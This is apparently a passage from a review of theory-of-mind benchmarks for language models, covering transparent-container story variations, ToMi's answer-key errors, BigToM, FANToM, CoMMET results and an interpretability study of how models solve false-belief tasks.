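Strachan and colleagues did not test people on the story in which Sam can see the popcorn through a transparent bag. Two other teams tested models on a full set of such stories. Natalie Shapira and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each correct 18.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) reported about 20% in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. To find the step at which the models go wrong, they added one missing inference at a time to 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each.

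| What the story adds about the character | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| ... and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| ... and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| ... and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining the word "transparent" did not help, which is evidence against Kosinski's suggestion that its meaning was the problem. GPT-4 needed the story to state that the character recognised the contents. Even with that statement, the smaller GPT-3.5 reached only 54%. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns but lack the common-sense inference from seeing something to recognising it. GPT-4 may instead follow the familiar plot, in which the label misleads, until the story says outright that the character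 recognises the contents, which would also fit the results.

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung and colleagues (2024) added labels to existing datasets to show who perceives each event. They then tested separately whether models can tell what a character perceives and whether they can work out the character's belief from that. Models did well on the first test and worse on the second.

### ToMi, a question set made from templates

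One of the datasets that Jung and colleagues labelled is ToMi, which Matthew Le and colleagues published in 2019. A program generates its short Sally-Anne stories by choosing characters, rooms, objects and containers. *TimeToM* (2024) gives two example questions: "Where will Sally look for celery?", which tests a *first-order* belief, and "Where does Sally believe Anne will look for celery?", which tests a *second-order* belief, a belief about a belief. Other questions ask where the object is now or where it was at the start. The two possible answers are the object's first and last locations, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

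In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, LeBras and colleagues (2022) reused ToMi to test GPT-3, which scored 60%, well below people. They concluded that GPT-3, one of the largest models of the time, lacked this kind of social intelligence. A few months later, Kosinski reported success with newer versions of GPT-3, so part of the disagreement comes from testing different models.

The average score alone is weak evidence of whether a model can track beliefs. In many ToMi questions the character's belief is true, so a model that always names the object's real location gets all of those right and every false-belief question wrong. Researchers can detect this strategy only by scoring true-belief and false-belief questions separately, as with the models that always answer "yes" to grammar questions.

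ToMi also contained errors. Its makers assumed that the choice of objects and containers doesn't affect the answer. According to Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, this is false for people, because the stories often leave unclear where a container is. People guess from what they know about houses, and their answers then don't match the answer key. Sclar and colleagues added a sentence after each unclear mention of a container, saying, for example, which room the basket is in. They also corrected wrong labels that earlier researchers had noticed on some second-order questions.

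Each repair had to be checked too. Jung and colleagues took their labels of who perceives what from a program by Sclar's team and reviewed 50 samples. The program had labelled a character's private opinion of an object as perceived by everybody in the room, so they corrected this and another type of error throughout the dataset. Errors in template-generated stories repeat, which makes the scores less reliable but the errors easy to fix once found.

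*Beyond Belief Nesting* (October 2026) found more problems with ToMi. It counted how many of the nested perspectives affect the answer to each of the 1,998 second-order questions in the test set. Both do in only 36.2% of the questions. The average is 1.36, so nearly all the others depend on one perspective, and a model can answer them without considering what Sally thinks about Anne. A program that derives the answers by logic agreed with ToMi's key on all 550 questions labelled "ToM", but on only 68% of the 1,448 labelled "no-ToM". On the remaining questions, more than 460, either the key is wrong or the program is built on different assumptions about who notices what.

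Newer datasets have similar faults. In Hi-ToM, which nests beliefs up to four levels deep, 138 of 600 questions appear twice with different official answers. Researchers still use ToMi, and *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) relied on 231 false-belief questions from a version that Sap's team had cleaned. ToMi can still show whether a model follows a simple story about moved objects. But a second-order score mostly measures first-order reasoning, and seven years after ToMi's publication, a high score could come from exposure to the test in training.

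### Collections written for models

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues designed BigToM in 2023 to match the size of ToMi with more natural stories. As *Think Twice* (2023) describes, they wrote a causal template that sets out what a character wants, perceives and first believes, and then an event that changes the situation. GPT-4 filled in the stories, including what the character believes or does afterwards, to produce 5,000 test items with 25 kinds of control. People rated the items higher than crowd-written ones and about as highly as expert-written ones. People also took the test, and GPT-4 answered in a similar pattern but less reliably.

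BigToM's template includes the controls that Kosinski added only after criticism, because researchers can vary whether the character notices the event. Its weakness is that GPT-4 was tested on stories it had written. Generated reading questions were also easier for most models than human-written ones, and their good ratings didn't reveal the difference.

FANToM, also from 2023, uses conversations in which one character leaves the group and the others go on talking. The questions are about what the absent character knows. Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues had a language model write the conversations and people check them. The dataset includes several types of question that need the same reasoning, such as what the character believes and who could answer a given question. A model that gets one type right and another wrong has probably not kept track of who heard what. This plot differs from the moved-cat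 story and is closer to what Pang and colleagues later asked for.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) based *CoMMET* on the theory of mind booklet, a psychological test for children that covers desires, emotions, sarcasm and moral judgement as well as beliefs. They showed Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro one story from the booklet at a time and asked for new stories with pictures. Three human experts reviewed everything and found few errors in the texts, although Gemini sometimes gave away the answer. The experts had to revise about 567 of the 844 pictures. The final dataset has 591 stories with 1,976 questions.

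The stories unfold in stages. In one, Leo asks for a red race car and then calls out that he wants a blue robot instead, but his mother doesn't hear. The cars are sold out, so she buys a robot and tells Leo the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. The last question is why Leo is surprised when he opens the bag. The answer has to explain that he thought the robots were sold out, because he didn't know she hadn't heard him. A story counts as solved only if every answer is right.

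Of the 399 stories that can be solved from the text, people solved 76%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 56%, GPT-4o 79%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 87% and Claude Opus 4.7 93%. Of the stories that are mainly about belief, people solved 84% and Claude Opus 4.7 98%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the best current models probably do at least this well on such stories.

The human scores may be unreliable. In several categories they are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that people answered only about eight stories in each. People solved 25% of the stories like Leo's, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.7. The open-ended questions may partly explain this gap. "He thought it was sold out" is a sensible answer about Leo, but a strict marker could reject it as incomplete, and models tend to write fuller explanations. The models' answers were marked by a model from the same family as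 the one that wrote the stories. There is no sign that this favoured Google, whose small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 85%, behind GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Why the verdicts differ

The table sets the main sources side by side. The results are for models from 2022 to 2024 unless a cell says otherwise.

| Test | Writer of the items | Number | Controls | Human results | Contamination risk | Models |
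|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski, final version | research assistant | 40 tasks, 640 prompts | three true-belief versions, all reversed | none on these stories; children's averages from 178 other studies | high for GPT-4, as early versions were public | GPT-3.5 20%, GPT-4 75% |
| Strachan and colleagues, standard false-belief test | psychologists | 7 stories, 3 of them new | another object moves | about 50 people, nearly perfect | high for the old stories, lower for the new | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly perfect |
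| Ullman's changes, as Strachan and colleagues used them | psychologists | 3 stories with 4 changes each | unchanged stories | 757 people, who failed two of the changes | moderate, as Ullman's examples were public | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed three of the changes |
| ToMi | program with templates | 1,998 second-order questions in the test set | true beliefs, reality, memory | people disagree with some keys | high, public since 2019 | GPT-3 60% |
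| BigToM | GPT-4, from researchers' templates | 5,000 | 25 kinds | people rated the items and took the test | low at release, but GPT-4 wrote them | GPT-4 similar to people, less reliable |
| CoMMET | Gemini 3.0 Pro, from a psychological test | 591 stories | opposite cases, such as shared and differing desires | 76%, from a small sample | low at release | GPT-4o 79%; Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) 93% |

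Across these studies, GPT-4 was nearly perfect on some tests, equal to a six-year-old on others and worse than a coin toss on stories with transparent containers. Most of these results come from versions released within a few months in 2023, so the differences are mainly due to the material and the scoring. The clearest case is GPT-3.5, which was nearly perfect on Strachan and colleagues' test but solved 20% of Kosinski's tasks. The gap between GPT-3's 60% and GPT-4's later success is at least partly due to the models themselves, though nobody in these studies ran both on the same stories under the same rules. Kosinski came closest, testing 11 models on the same 40 tasks. All the models up to 6.7 billion parameters failed every task.

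Newer models make different mistakes. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), the most common error was naming the first place where the characters had been together. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best of three models on first-order stories and the worst on second-order ones.

Scores also don't show how a model reaches its answers. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside two open models, mainly Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. They found a group of components in the middle layers that respond when a representation no longer matches the current state of the world. The same components respond when the representation is a photograph taken before something in the scene moved, although a photograph has no beliefs. They also respond in tasks that use no natural language.

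Psychologists use false photographs as a control for false-belief stories because both require the reader to keep outdated information apart from the facts, but only the stories involve a mind. Part of these models' success on false-belief stories therefore comes from a general skill that helps with theory of mind but isn't specific to it. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have an ability specific to beliefs. None of the tests in the table includes photographs, so none could have revealed the role of the general skill. Researchers could add photographs to any of the tests by replacing Sam with a camera.
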